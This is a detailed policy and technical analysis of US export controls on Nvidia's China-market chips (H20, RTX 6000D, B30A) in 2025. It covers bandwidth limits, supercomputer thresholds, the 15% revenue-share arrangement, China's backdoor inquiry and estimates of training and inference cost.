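Nvidia's filing names the kinds of bandwidth that counted but gives no numbers. The only published figures come from a Financial Times report about a notice that Intel sent its Chinese customers. According to investingLive's account of that report, a chip needed a licence if it met any of three limits: 1,400 GB per second of total DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB per second of input-output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB per second for the two together. TrendForce (2025) lists the same limits but takes them from the same report, so it does not independently confirm them. Nvidia's letter may also have been worded differently from Intel's. A chip with 2,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth would exceed the DRAM limit in Intel's notice without matching the H20.

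| Measure | Limit | H20 | Licence needed on this measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, at the H20's performance density | 4,800 (2,400 for advance notice) | 2,368 | No |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,400 (reported) | 4,000 | Yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,100 (reported) | about 1,028 | No |
| Memory and interconnect bandwidth together (GB per second) | 1,700 (reported) | about 5,028 | Yes |

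The H20 still met the published limits on computing power, which stayed in force, but its memory put it over the new limits. The Financial Times report described the H20 as far above the requirements, which is true of its memory bandwidth and the combined total. Its interconnect bandwidth, counting NVLink and PCIe in both directions, is slightly below the reported limit.

The April letters covered chips with fast memory regardless of their computing power, whereas the October 2022 limit on links had applied only to chips with high computing power. The letters closed the gap that the H20 had used.

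The reported limits left chip designers few options. One stack of HBM3, the kind of high-bandwidth memory on the H100, can deliver about 819 GB per second, so two stacks at full speed would exceed the 1,400 GB per second allowed for memory. The combined limit also makes NVLink nearly unusable. A chip with the H20's links would have 672 GB per second left for memory, enough to generate about 10 tokens per second for one user of the standard 70-billion-parameter model. A chip with only a PCIe connection could use nearly all of the 1,400 GB per second and generate about 20 tokens per second, compared with a maximum of 57 for the H20.

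To match the total memory bandwidth of a group of H20s, a buyer would need almost three times as many of these slower chips, connected by much slower links. The letters therefore made decode more expensive but did not change how much arithmetic a permitted chip could do.

### How large a cluster counts as a supercomputer

BIS defines a supercomputer by its arithmetic speed and physical volume, not its memory bandwidth. If the H20 had a third of its memory bandwidth, it would take the same number of chips to reach the threshold. The supercomputer risk therefore does not explain why the letters limit bandwidth. More likely, BIS wanted to stop the H20 and cited the supercomputer risk because section 744.23 allows a letter only when there is a risk of one of the uses it lists.

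Still, the risk was plausible. By the Institute for Progress's count, 2,700 H20s make a supercomputer. At $12,000 each, they would cost $32 million, or 0.2% of the $16 billion of H20s that Chinese companies had ordered. To keep every cluster below the threshold, the buyers would have had to split their 1.33 million chips among at least 494 clusters. The institute thought this unlikely, because large clusters are more efficient for training. For comparison, xAI's Colossus, then the largest AI cluster, had about 200,000 chips.

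The standard training calculation supports the institute's view. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about two years on 2,700 H20s, compared with 90 days on 21,700. Any company using H20s to train a model of that size in a reasonable time would almost certainly want a cluster above the threshold.

The argument is weaker for inference. Ant Group ran DeepSeek's R1 on groups of eight H20s for prefill and sixteen for decode. A company could fill a data centre with hundreds of such groups that need little communication with each other. BIS, in a note to the definition, describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled" cores, and it is debatable whether independent groups in one building would form a single system.

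The institute used the TF32 format. At full 32-bit speed, reaching the threshold takes 4,500 H20s, and even that many would need about 14 months for the standard run.

The institute wrote that the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 probably broke the supercomputer restriction too, but this depends on the number format used to measure performance. The cluster's 2,048 H800s would reach about 1,000 petaflops in TF32, five times the threshold. At full 32-bit precision, an H100 or H800 does 67 trillion operations per second, so the total is only about 137 petaflops and the cluster is legal on this test. The definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" petaflops, which fits full 32-bit precision better than TF32.

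Another weakness in the definition is that it counts only the computing power inside 41,600 cubic feet. In the institute's layout, about 7,350 H20s would fit in that space, enough to exceed the threshold in either format. But an operator who gave each rack 62% more room would bring the full 32-bit figure down to 200 petaflops per 41,600 cubic feet, and could arguably then extend the cluster indefinitely. Reaching the same figure in TF32 would take 2.7 times the original room. The institute acknowledged that BIS does not specify how much floor space to include or whether cooling equipment counts.

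So the threshold was low enough to make the government's concern reasonable, but it would have been hard to enforce against a careful buyer. The letters avoided this problem by requiring a licence for every H20, whatever the size of the cluster.

### What the requirement cost Nvidia

Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. The actual charge, reported in May, was lower, at $4.5 billion, because the company had found other uses for some of the materials (NVIDIA, 2025). A year later, NVIDIA (2026) gave the same figure and reported a gross margin of 60.5% for the quarter of the charge, against 74.9% for the same quarter of 2026.

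The charge does not include lost sales. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, before the licence requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. At $12,000 per chip, the unshipped H20s number about 208,000, or 31,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost ten times the number of chips needed for the standard training run. Bloomberg estimated that Nvidia could lose $14 billion to $18 billion in revenue over a full year, according to TrendForce.

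Nvidia could still sell the chip elsewhere. In the following quarter it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and released $180 million of its reserves for unsold stock. But few buyers with access to an H100 or H200 would have had much reason to choose an H20, and H20 revenue fell by about $4 billion from the previous quarter.

### The July reversal and the 15% share

On 15 July, Nvidia announced that it was again applying for licences to sell the H20 in China, and that the US government had assured it of approval. AMD made a similar announcement about the MI308. The licence requirement remained in force, but the government had changed how it intended to treat applications.

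The chip and the supercomputer risk were the same as in April, but relations between the two governments had changed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer linked the decision to a trade framework under which China appeared to have resumed licensing rare earth mineral exports, while the United States did the same for certain jet engines and ethane. Fortune (2025) also described the decision as part of a trade truce.

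The decision divided opinion in Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some advocates of looser controls expect sales to make Chinese companies more dependent on US suppliers. Opponents reply that the chips would fill gaps in what China can make for itself. Some members of Congress also objected to President Trump negotiating over export controls with China at all.

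In August, the government added the condition that Nvidia and AMD give it 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had negotiated him down. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, chief financial officer Colette Kress described the 15% only as something officials had said they expected. The government had not published a regulation to put it into effect.

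The legality of such a regulation was doubtful. The US Constitution prohibits taxes on goods "exported from any State". In 1998, the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the exporter's use of the port. A charge set as a percentage of revenue has the same problem, since it also depends on the value of the goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

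The government could reply that Nvidia had agreed voluntarily to pay. It could also point out that an H20 made in Taiwan and shipped directly to China is not exported from a US state, though this would not answer the objection under the 2018 act. A court might never have to decide, because Nvidia had the clearest grounds to sue but wanted the licences. Fortune reported, however, that Nvidia had warned investors that a revenue share could lead to litigation.

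The arrangement also weakened the security case for the licence requirement. A payment to the US Treasury does not stop a customer from building a supercomputer, and it gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

Nvidia earned little under the licences, so a 15% share for the government would be small. By late August the government had licensed sales to some Chinese customers, but Nvidia had not yet shipped them any chips. Kress said the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the political problems were resolved, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million. NVIDIA's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its annual report of February 2026, puts the revenue under those licences at about $60 million, 15% of which would be about $9 million.

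$60 million buys about 5,000 H20s at $12,000 each, or 750 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for a supercomputer under BIS's definition, but less than a quarter of what the standard training run requires.

### China's questions about backdoors

By the time the licences arrived, the Chinese government had begun to discourage purchases. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider access or control the chip, and to provide supporting documents. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by unnamed US experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either feature.

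In the April paper that called for a halt to H20 sales, the Institute for Progress recommended that BIS reward chipmakers for adding location checks. In the method it favoured, a chip answers a signal from a server whose position is known, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip can be. This would reveal the country but not the exact site, would need no extra hardware, and would not give anyone control of the chip. The institute also wrote that leading US chip companies had done little to introduce such checks, partly because they profited indirectly from smuggling. That counts against the idea that the H20 already had them, although a software update could in principle add them later.

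Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either. He argued against building such features in future because hackers could exploit any hidden control. He distinguished them from optional software that a customer knows about and can switch off.

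In mid-August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast for the next quarter. In September, the Chinese government told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D.

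## July to September 2025: the RTX 6000D, a card built to need no licence

Nvidia introduced the RTX 6000D in July 2025, during the same visit to Beijing when it announced the return of the H20, according to the Financial Times report *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, 2025). The H20 still needed a licence, but Nvidia designed the new card to need none. It started from the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation and server card for graphics and AI, and cut the computing power and memory until the card fell under both the 2023 thresholds and the bandwidth limits of April 2025.

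### One card, several names

The card's full name is RTX Pro 6000D, but early press reports used other names too. heise online's *Cat and mouse*, relaying a Reuters report, called it the "B40 or RTX Pro 6000D". The news site The Information then reported on a chip called the B30. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly developing new AI chip for China that meets export controls* suggested that the names might refer to variants of one family, with GDDR7 memory and the processors from Nvidia's gaming cards.

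The Information also reported that buyers could connect several B30s, which many people took to mean NVLink. Tom's Hardware was doubtful, because Nvidia's consumer processors had lacked NVLink since the previous generation. It thought Nvidia would more likely connect the cards through network adapters with built-in PCIe switches. The server maker HPE lists only a PCIe connection in its published specifications for the RTX 6000D.

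The B30A is a separate and much stronger design, despite the similar name. In *Nvidia's new B30A chip*, Blackwood describes the B30A as a training chip and the RTX 6000D as one for inference and professional visualisation.

### How Nvidia cut down the RTX Pro 6000

The RTX 6000D and the RTX Pro 6000 both use the GB202, the same processor as the RTX 5090 gaming card. The RTX 6000D has 19,968 active general-purpose cores, compared with 24,064 in the RTX Pro 6000, and runs at 2,430 MHz instead of more than 2,600, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 6000D “Blackwell Pro For China” Tested*. These changes lower the speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic by 23%, from 126 to 97 trillion operations per second, according to Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips*.

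Nvidia cut the card's speed at AI arithmetic much further. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Specs* puts the RTX Pro 6000 at about 504 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. A 23% cut would leave almost 390 trillion, but HPE lists the RTX 6000D at 148 trillion. Nvidia therefore seems to have slowed the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in neural networks, separately from the rest of the processor.

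HPE's figures are somewhat uncertain. HPE does not state whether they are dense, and it lists the same throughput for the RTX Pro 6000 as for the RTX Pro 4500, which has less than half as many cores. But the RTX 6000D's 148, 296 and 593 trillion operations per second at 16, 8 and 4 bits all give a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which a broader advance-notice requirement begins. This suggests the figures are dense. If they assumed sparsity, the TPP would be half that, and Nvidia would have given up computing power for no apparent reason.

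The card has 84 GB of memory. The RTX Pro 6000 has 32 memory chips of 3 GB each, and the teardown showed that Nvidia fitted only 28 to the RTX 6000D. The smaller number of chips also explains its bandwidth. The server version of the RTX Pro 6000 reaches 1,597 GB per second, according to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition PCIe Gen5 GPU*, and seven eighths of that is about 1,397. HPE and Reuters' *Nvidia Debuts RTX6000D to Weak China Demand* (2025) both give 1,398 for the RTX 6000D.

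Wccftech and Club386 give a higher figure, about 1,570 GB per second. They apparently started from the workstation version of the RTX Pro 6000, which has faster memory, rated by Nvidia at 1,792 GB per second. Seven eighths of that is 1,568, which would put the card over the reported limit of 1,400. The lower figure of 1,398 is only 2 GB per second under the limit, which also suggests that Nvidia was working to the same number as in Intel's notice.

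Under such a limit, HBM would have had little advantage, because Nvidia could reach the permitted speed with GDDR7.

### Which limit on computing power applies

If the RTX 6000D were purely a workstation card, the 2023 rule would have allowed it a TPP of almost 4,800 without a licence or advance notice, but Nvidia gave it about half that.

Nvidia used nearly the whole allowance for another card, the RTX 5090D, a version of the RTX 5090 for Chinese gamers. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* lists it at 2,375 "AI TOPS", Nvidia's marketing measure, which counts 4-bit operations with sparsity. Without sparsity the figure is half that, so the TPP is 1,187.5 × 4 = 4,750. The difference between the two cards suggests Nvidia expected BIS to treat the RTX 6000D as a data-centre product.

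The hardware supports this reading. The card in the teardown had no fan and relied on a server's airflow, and HPE sells it as a "Server Edition". Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), however, calls it a workstation chip that buyers can repurpose for AI.

It meets the stricter test in any case. HMC Tech gives the GB202 an area of 762 square millimetres, so the performance density is:

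2,372 ÷ 762 ≈ 3.1

The card's performance density is below 3.2, the threshold at which Nvidia would have to notify BIS. The margin is small, because a die smaller than about 741 square millimetres would have put the card over that threshold.

| Measure | Limit | RTX 6000D |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, for a data-centre chip with a density below 3.2 | 2,400 for advance notice, 4,800 for a licence | 2,372 |
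| TPP, for a chip not meant for data centres | 4,800 | 2,372 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,400 (reported) | 1,398 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,100 (reported) | 128 |
| Memory and interconnect bandwidth together (GB per second) | 1,700 (reported) | 1,526 |

Some of this rests on indirect evidence. Neither the text of Nvidia's April letter nor the company's classification of the card is public. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* noted in September 2025 that Nvidia had not released formal specifications. HPE added the card to its sheet only in March 2026.

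The supercomputer restriction probably still applies. Each RTX 6000D can perform 97 trillion full 32-bit operations per second, so about 2,060 of them would reach the 200-petaflop threshold, compared with 4,500 H20s. Graphics work uses 32-bit arithmetic heavily, so it takes fewer graphics cards than AI chips with the same TPP to reach the threshold.

### Inference on one card

| | RTX 6000D | RTX Pro 6000 (server version) | RTX 5090 | H20 |
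|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second, dense (trillions) | 593 | about 2,000 | 1,676 | None |
| TPP | 2,372 | about 8,000 | about 6,700 | 2,368 |
| Memory (GB) | 84 | 96 | 32 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,398 | 1,597 | 1,790 | 4,000 |
| NVLink (GB per second) | None | None | None | 900 |
| Price | about $7,000 | $8,500 at launch (workstation version) | $1,999 at launch, from $3,500 in China | $10,000 to $12,000 |
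| Decode limit for one user, 70-billion-parameter model (tokens per second) | 20 | 23 | Model does not fit | 57 |

The launch prices are from StorageReview's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Workstation GPU Review*, and the grey-market Chinese price of the RTX 5090 is from Tom's Hardware. Reuters reported the other two prices, including around 50,000 yuan for the RTX 6000D.

The RTX 6000D and the H20 have the same computing power at 16 and 8 bits, so the main differences between them are in memory and links. For decode, the standard calculation gives:

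1,398 GB per second ÷ 70 GB ≈ 20 tokens per second

That is about a third of the H20's speed. The gap widens with several users, because the RTX 6000D also has less memory for storing their conversations. With the 70-billion-parameter model loaded, it has 14 GB left, enough for ten conversations of 4,096 tokens, while an H20 has room for 19 such conversations. When both chips are handling as many conversations as they can hold, the H20 produces about 4.7 times as many tokens in total and costs 1.4 to 1.7 times as much.

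The RTX 6000D does better at prefill. With 16-bit arithmetic, both chips need at least 1.9 seconds to process the 2,000-token prompt. The RTX 6000D can cut that minimum to about 0.47 seconds by using 4-bit numbers, if the model still works well at that precision, while the H20's minimum is 0.95 seconds, using 8-bit numbers. A company that already owned H20s could therefore use RTX 6000Ds for prefill and keep the H20s for decode, much as ByteDance paired H20s with cheaper L40S cards.

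### Large models and training runs

DeepSeek's R1 takes up 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter, and a server with eight RTX 6000Ds has 8 × 84 = 672 GB. That leaves 125 MB per card, enough for the records of about 1,800 tokens if every card keeps its own copy. The serving software needs memory too, so in practice the model does not fit. An operator would have to add a second server or store the parameters at 4 bits, which would take about 336 GB and leave 42 GB free on each card.

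When a model is split across cards, the speed of the links between them also matters. NVIDIA advertises servers for the RTX Pro 6000 that connect eight cards at up to 800 GB per second, less than the NVLink speed of a single H20. Tom's Hardware argued that communication between cards would become the bottleneck for large models, but it compared NVLink with PCIe 4.0. The RTX 6000D uses PCIe 5.0, which is twice as fast.

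The standard training run needs about 21,700 cards, the same number as with H20s, if the cards reach 40% of their peak, which they probably would not in a cluster that large. Training with a standard method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips also store the corrections to each parameter and a running history of them. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1,120 GB, so the developer has to divide even one copy among at least 14 cards.

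One common way to train a large model is to split every layer across the eight cards in a server. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, each card must then send about 9 megabytes for every training token, which takes 0.14 milliseconds over PCIe and 0.02 over the H20's NVLink. Each card's share of the arithmetic takes at least 0.35 milliseconds, so PCIe could add up to 40% to that time, compared with 6% for NVLink. The slowdown would be much worse on a faster chip such as the H100, which would finish the arithmetic in 0.05 milliseconds and, if limited to PCIe, spend most of its time waiting for data.

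The same PCIe connection also carries traffic between servers, and a cluster of 21,700 cards has more than 2,700 servers. If utilisation fell to 20%, an assumed figure, the run would need 43,400 cards. A reasonable range is therefore 21,700 to 43,400 cards, costing about $150 million to $300 million, compared with about $260 million for the 21,700 H20s needed for the same run. Counting the chips but not the extra servers, the RTX 6000D is cheaper for training as long as its utilisation stays above roughly 23%.

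### Work that suits the card

The RTX 6000D is best at jobs that fit on one card. A language model with 30 billion parameters takes 30 GB at 8 bits per parameter, which leaves 54 GB for conversations and allows up to 47 tokens per second for one user. Lenovo Press recommends the full RTX Pro 6000 for running and fine-tuning language models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. The RTX 6000D can do the same kind of work more slowly. Fine-tuning often needs far less memory than training a whole model because it changes only a small set of added parameters.

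The RTX 6000D also suits image and video generation. Most image generators start from noise and refine the whole picture over many steps, doing a lot of arithmetic for each parameter they read, so the card's slow memory matters less than in decode. The card is still much slower at this than an RTX Pro 6000, because Nvidia cut its AI arithmetic speed by about 70%.

The RTX 6000D keeps most of the RTX Pro 6000's speed in graphics and general computing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D squeaks ahead of RTX 5090D in Geekbench OpenCL* reports a score of 390,656, which is 5% below the server version of the RTX Pro 6000. The benchmark is imprecise, since the workstation version scored lower than both, but the small gap is consistent with Nvidia having mainly slowed the circuits for AI.

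### Weak demand in September 2025

Analysts expected the card to sell well. JPMorgan forecast that Nvidia would produce 1.5 million in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley wrote of 2 million in the pipeline. The trade publication DigiTimes reported a target of one to two million by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market* (2025). Sales of 1.5 million cards at $7,000 each would bring in $10.5 billion and provide computing power equal to about 224,000 H100s.

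On 16 September, the week Nvidia reportedly began shipping the card, Reuters reported that demand was lukewarm and some large technology companies had decided not to order it. Two people who knew about procurement discussions told Reuters that buyers considered it expensive for what it did. Sample tests had shown it was slower than the RTX 5090, which US rules barred from China but grey-market dealers sold there for less than half the 6000D's price.

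The specifications make that result plausible. The RTX 5090 has 28% more memory bandwidth and 2.8 times the 4-bit computing power, so it should be faster at both decode and prefill for any model that fits in its memory. With a 24-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, memory bandwidth limits decode for one user to about 75 tokens per second on the RTX 5090 and 58 on the RTX 6000D.

The RTX 5090's weakness is its 32 GB of memory. Two of them cost about as much as one RTX 6000D but hold only 64 GB in total, and when a model is split across both, data has to pass between them over PCIe. Tom's Hardware reported that some dealers sold modified RTX 5090s with 80 GB or more. A company that needed a large, legal and regular supply could not easily rely on such cards, so the price comparison probably mattered less to the biggest buyers.

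Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were also waiting to learn whether Nvidia would fill orders for the H20, and they hoped that Washington would approve the B30A. For a company running large language models, the H20's extra bandwidth easily justified its higher price. Asked about the weak demand, an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the market was competitive and that the company offered the best products it could.

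### The instruction to stop buying

The next day, the Financial Times, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX 6000D and cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the cards and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers. After the instruction, they told the suppliers to stop.

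Early accounts made the ban sound broader than the evidence supports. The Financial Times first wrote that it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word, according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Bloomberg's sources also described an instruction about the RTX 6000D. The regulator had not announced the decision, and the reports concerned large technology companies, not every buyer in China. The card also remained on the market. In April 2026, HPE was still testing servers with it, for sale only in China, Hong Kong and Macau.

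The reported reason was that China no longer needed the card. Regulators had asked Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu how their AI chips compared with Nvidia's chips for China. One of Wu and colleagues' sources said the regulators had concluded that Chinese chips matched or exceeded the Nvidia products that US rules allowed. An industry insider described a "top-level consensus" that domestic supply would be enough.

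The first claim is easy to support on computing power. By McGuire's estimate, Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,700, more than five times the RTX 6000D's. It compares less well with the H20, which the Institute for Progress rated well above it at inference. The claim about supply is the weakest. The Financial Times had reported that Chinese chipmakers wanted to triple their output of AI processors in 2026, but McGuire expected Huawei to remain far short of the numbers it needed.

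The Chinese government may also have had reasons it did not give the companies. It had accused Nvidia of breaking China's anti-monopoly law that Monday, while US and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid. Refusing a product the United States was willing to sell could strengthen China's position in those talks. It also guaranteed customers for Chinese chipmakers.

The ban can explain only part of the weak demand, though Tom's Hardware suggested it might be the real reason. Wu and colleagues describe companies that were still testing the card and planning orders when the instruction came, and Reuters' sources complained about price and performance, not about the regulator. Even 100,000 cards would have been less than 7% of JPMorgan's forecast, so sales were probably going to fall far short of expectations anyway. The regulator then stopped most of the remaining orders. Its earlier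 warnings about the H20 may also have made companies cautious about any Nvidia chip.

The instruction also made H20 sales less likely, although the confirmed reports do not say that it covered the H20. Regulators had already asked companies to justify buying H20s instead of Chinese chips, and had now moved from discouraging purchases to forbidding them. An executive at one of the technology companies told the Financial Times that people had earlier hoped for renewed supplies from Nvidia, but that now "it's all hands on deck to build the domestic system". Nvidia's revenue of only about $60 million under its August licences is consistent with that change, but H20 shipments had already stalled over other issues, including the US government's 15% share.

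## August to November 2025: the B30A is proposed and refused

Nvidia's largest Chinese customers had been hoping for a stronger chip than the H20 or the RTX 6000D. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia was developing one, tentatively called the B30A, based on Blackwell, Nvidia's newest architecture. The B30A would exceed the limits in the export rules several times over, so Nvidia could sell it in China only if the US government granted licences.

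Nvidia has not published specifications for the B30A. All figures for it come from press reports, which mostly cite unnamed sources, and from analysts' estimates based on those reports.

### Half of a B300

The B300, Nvidia's flagship data-centre chip in 2025, has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. The B30A would have a single die, half the B300's raw computing power, and both HBM and NVLink, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* lists rumoured specifications of four HBM stacks holding 144 GB, a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second and a power draw of about 700 watts, each half the B300's figure. The NVLink speed was unknown, and Nvidia might have reduced the number of links to make large clusters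 harder to build.

The chip would have been easy to produce. Tom's Hardware noted that its single die and four memory stacks suited a cheaper packaging method than the B300 needs, and that earlier rumours had described a similar product, the B300A, for the general market. Nvidia could also have shifted production between the B300 and the B30A depending on whether Washington approved the sales, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, a study for the Institute for Progress by Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025).

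The rumoured 4-bit speed is 7,500 trillion operations per second, which gives the TPP that most analysts use:

TPP = 7,500 × 4 = 30,000

Tom's Hardware also lists 5,000 trillion operations at 8 bits and 2,500 trillion at 16 bits. Either would give a TPP of 40,000, so those two entries probably assume sparsity and the 4-bit one does not. The dense figures would then be half as high:

2,500 × 8 = 1,250 × 16 = 20,000

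The 4-bit circuits therefore raise the chip's TPP by 50% without making a 16-bit training run any faster. They also put it over the TPP limit of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review. The B30A's TPP is 30,000 with them and would be 20,000 without them.

Published estimates of how far the B30A exceeds the 2023 thresholds differ because they use different thresholds. Adamson and colleagues get "more than 18 times" by dividing 30,000 by 1,600, the level at which a chip with high performance density needs a licence. The news site Domino Theory cites an analysis by Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, who gets more than 12 times, which matches the 2,400 threshold for advance notice. The B30A is at about six times the main threshold of 4,800. Its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the reported limit in the April 2025 letters. On these figures the chip would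 have needed a licence, although Tom's Hardware wrote that it would still meet US export controls.

### The B30A beside other chips

| | B30A (reported) | H20 | H100 | H200 | B300 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, dense (trillions) | 1,250 | 148 | 989.5 | 989.5 | 2,500 | about 790 |
| 8-bit floating-point operations per second, dense (trillions) | 2,500 | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 5,000 | None |
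| 4-bit floating-point operations per second, dense (trillions) | 7,500 | None | None | None | 15,000 | None |
| TPP | 30,000 | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 60,000 | about 12,700 |
| Memory (GB) | 144 | 96 | 80 | 141 | 288 | 128 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 | 8,000 | 3,200 |
| Chips for 10^25 operations in 90 days | 2,600 | 21,700 | 3,250 | 3,250 | 1,300 | 4,100 |
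| Decode limit for one user, 70-billion-parameter model (tokens per second) | 57 | 57 | 48 | 69 | 114 | 46 |

Adamson and colleagues put the B30A's TPP at almost twice the H100's and more than 12 times the H20's. The differences are smaller at 16 bits, where the B30A is 26% faster than the H100 and 8.4 times as fast as the H20. Its TPP is more than twice that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, but at 16 bits it is about 1.6 times as fast. The gap with Huawei in practice might have been wider because, according to Adamson and colleagues, Huawei's software is prone to malfunctions that are hard to fix, especially in large clusters.

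For training, the standard calculation gives:

chips = 10^25 ÷ (7,776,000 seconds × 1,250 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.4) ≈ 2,600

At the reported price of about $22,500 each, the B30As would cost $58 million, compared with about $260 million for the H20s. They would draw 1.8 megawatts, and the H20s 8.7. A run ten times larger would take about 26,000 B30As, which one large company could plausibly buy and house.

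The supercomputer restriction might not have stopped such a cluster. Tom's Hardware lists the B30A at 41.5 trillion full 32-bit operations per second, so 2,600 of them would reach about 107 petaflops, roughly half the 200-petaflop threshold. If performance were counted in TF32 instead, about 320 chips would exceed the threshold.

The B30A is no faster than the H20 at decode with one user. The two chips have the same memory bandwidth, which limits both to about 57 tokens per second.

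The B30A's larger memory lets it serve more users at once. After loading the 70-billion-parameter model, it has 74 GB left, enough for 55 conversations of 4,096 tokens, while the H20 has room for 19. With both memories full, the B30A would produce about 1.9 times as many tokens per second in total as the H20. It would cost about twice as much, so a buyer would gain little by choosing it for this kind of work. The B30A's advantage would be greater in very large services, where computing power also limits decode.

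The B30A would have improved most on the H20 in prefill. Processing the 2,000-token prompt would take at least 0.22 seconds with 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.9 on the H20. If the model works well with 4-bit numbers, the minimum falls to about 0.04 seconds, while the H20 cannot go below 0.95. Prefill for long documents and conversation histories would speed up in the same proportion.

Eight B30As have 1,152 GB of memory. DeepSeek's R1 would take up 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter and leave 60 GB free on each chip, five times as much as with eight H20s.

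### What a B30A cluster would cost

Trump and other officials described chips for China by how far they fell short of Nvidia's best. But Saif Khan, a co-author of the Institute for Progress study and a former White House technology official, told Domino Theory that China could match a B300 data centre by buying twice as many B30As. The study estimates the extra cost.

Adamson and colleagues started from reported prices of $53,000 for a B300 and $22,500 for a B30A. No prices existed for servers with eight B30As, so they used two older products as a guide. A server with eight H200s cost about ten times as much as one H200, and a server with eight H20s cost about 13 times as much as one H20. The multiple is higher for the cheaper chip because the rest of the server costs about the same. Applying the first multiple to the B300 and the second to the B30A gives server prices of $530,000 and $293,000.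 Two B30A servers, which match one B300 server in computing power and memory bandwidth, would cost 1.1 times as much.

Twice as many chips need about twice as much networking equipment. For energy, the study assumes that a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, the ratio between H200 and H20 servers, so two B30A servers would use slightly less than one B300 server. The study then weights each item by its typical share of the cost of a training cluster, using data from the research group Epoch AI:

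| | Share of a B300 cluster's cost | B30A cost relative to B300 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Networking | 19% | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.24 |

The power assumption is doubtful. The H20 draws less power than the H200 because Nvidia disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, whereas the B30A would run a full Blackwell die. If the B30A used half the B300's power, as the rumoured 700 watts implies, energy costs would be equal and the total would barely change, to 1.26.

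The price of the chip has a larger effect. The B30A cluster would cost 1.16 times as much as the B300 cluster at $20,000 per B30A, and 1.33 times as much at $25,000. Utilisation could matter even more. The study assumes that both clusters reach the same fraction of their peak computing power, because the two chips have the same ratio of computing power to bandwidth. But splitting a job over twice as many chips requires more communication, and Nvidia might have weakened the links between them. If the B30A cluster's utilisation fell from 40% to 35%, its cost would be about 1.4 times that of the B300 cluster.

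Even so, the penalty is modest compared with the H20's. For the standard training run, the H20s alone cost almost four times as much as the B300s that could do the same work. Adamson and colleagues argue that the Chinese government could easily cover the extra 20% with subsidies. More broadly, they argue that halving a chip's performance does little to limit a buyer if its price also halves.

### Nine scenarios for 2026

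The same study estimates how much new computing power each country would obtain in 2026 under different export policies. It measures this in B300-equivalents, which are total TPP divided by 60,000, the TPP of one B300. US companies would make 6.89 million B300-equivalents, including 4.34 million from Nvidia, and Chinese companies would make 167,000. Buyers in the United States would get 75% of the US-designed chips that did not go to China, and buyers in other countries would get 25%.

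Each scenario combines a level of sales or smuggling with an assumption about supply. If supply is elastic, manufacturers make extra chips for China and US buyers get as many as before. If it is inelastic, every chip that goes to China is one that someone else does not get. The quantities below follow from the study's assumptions:

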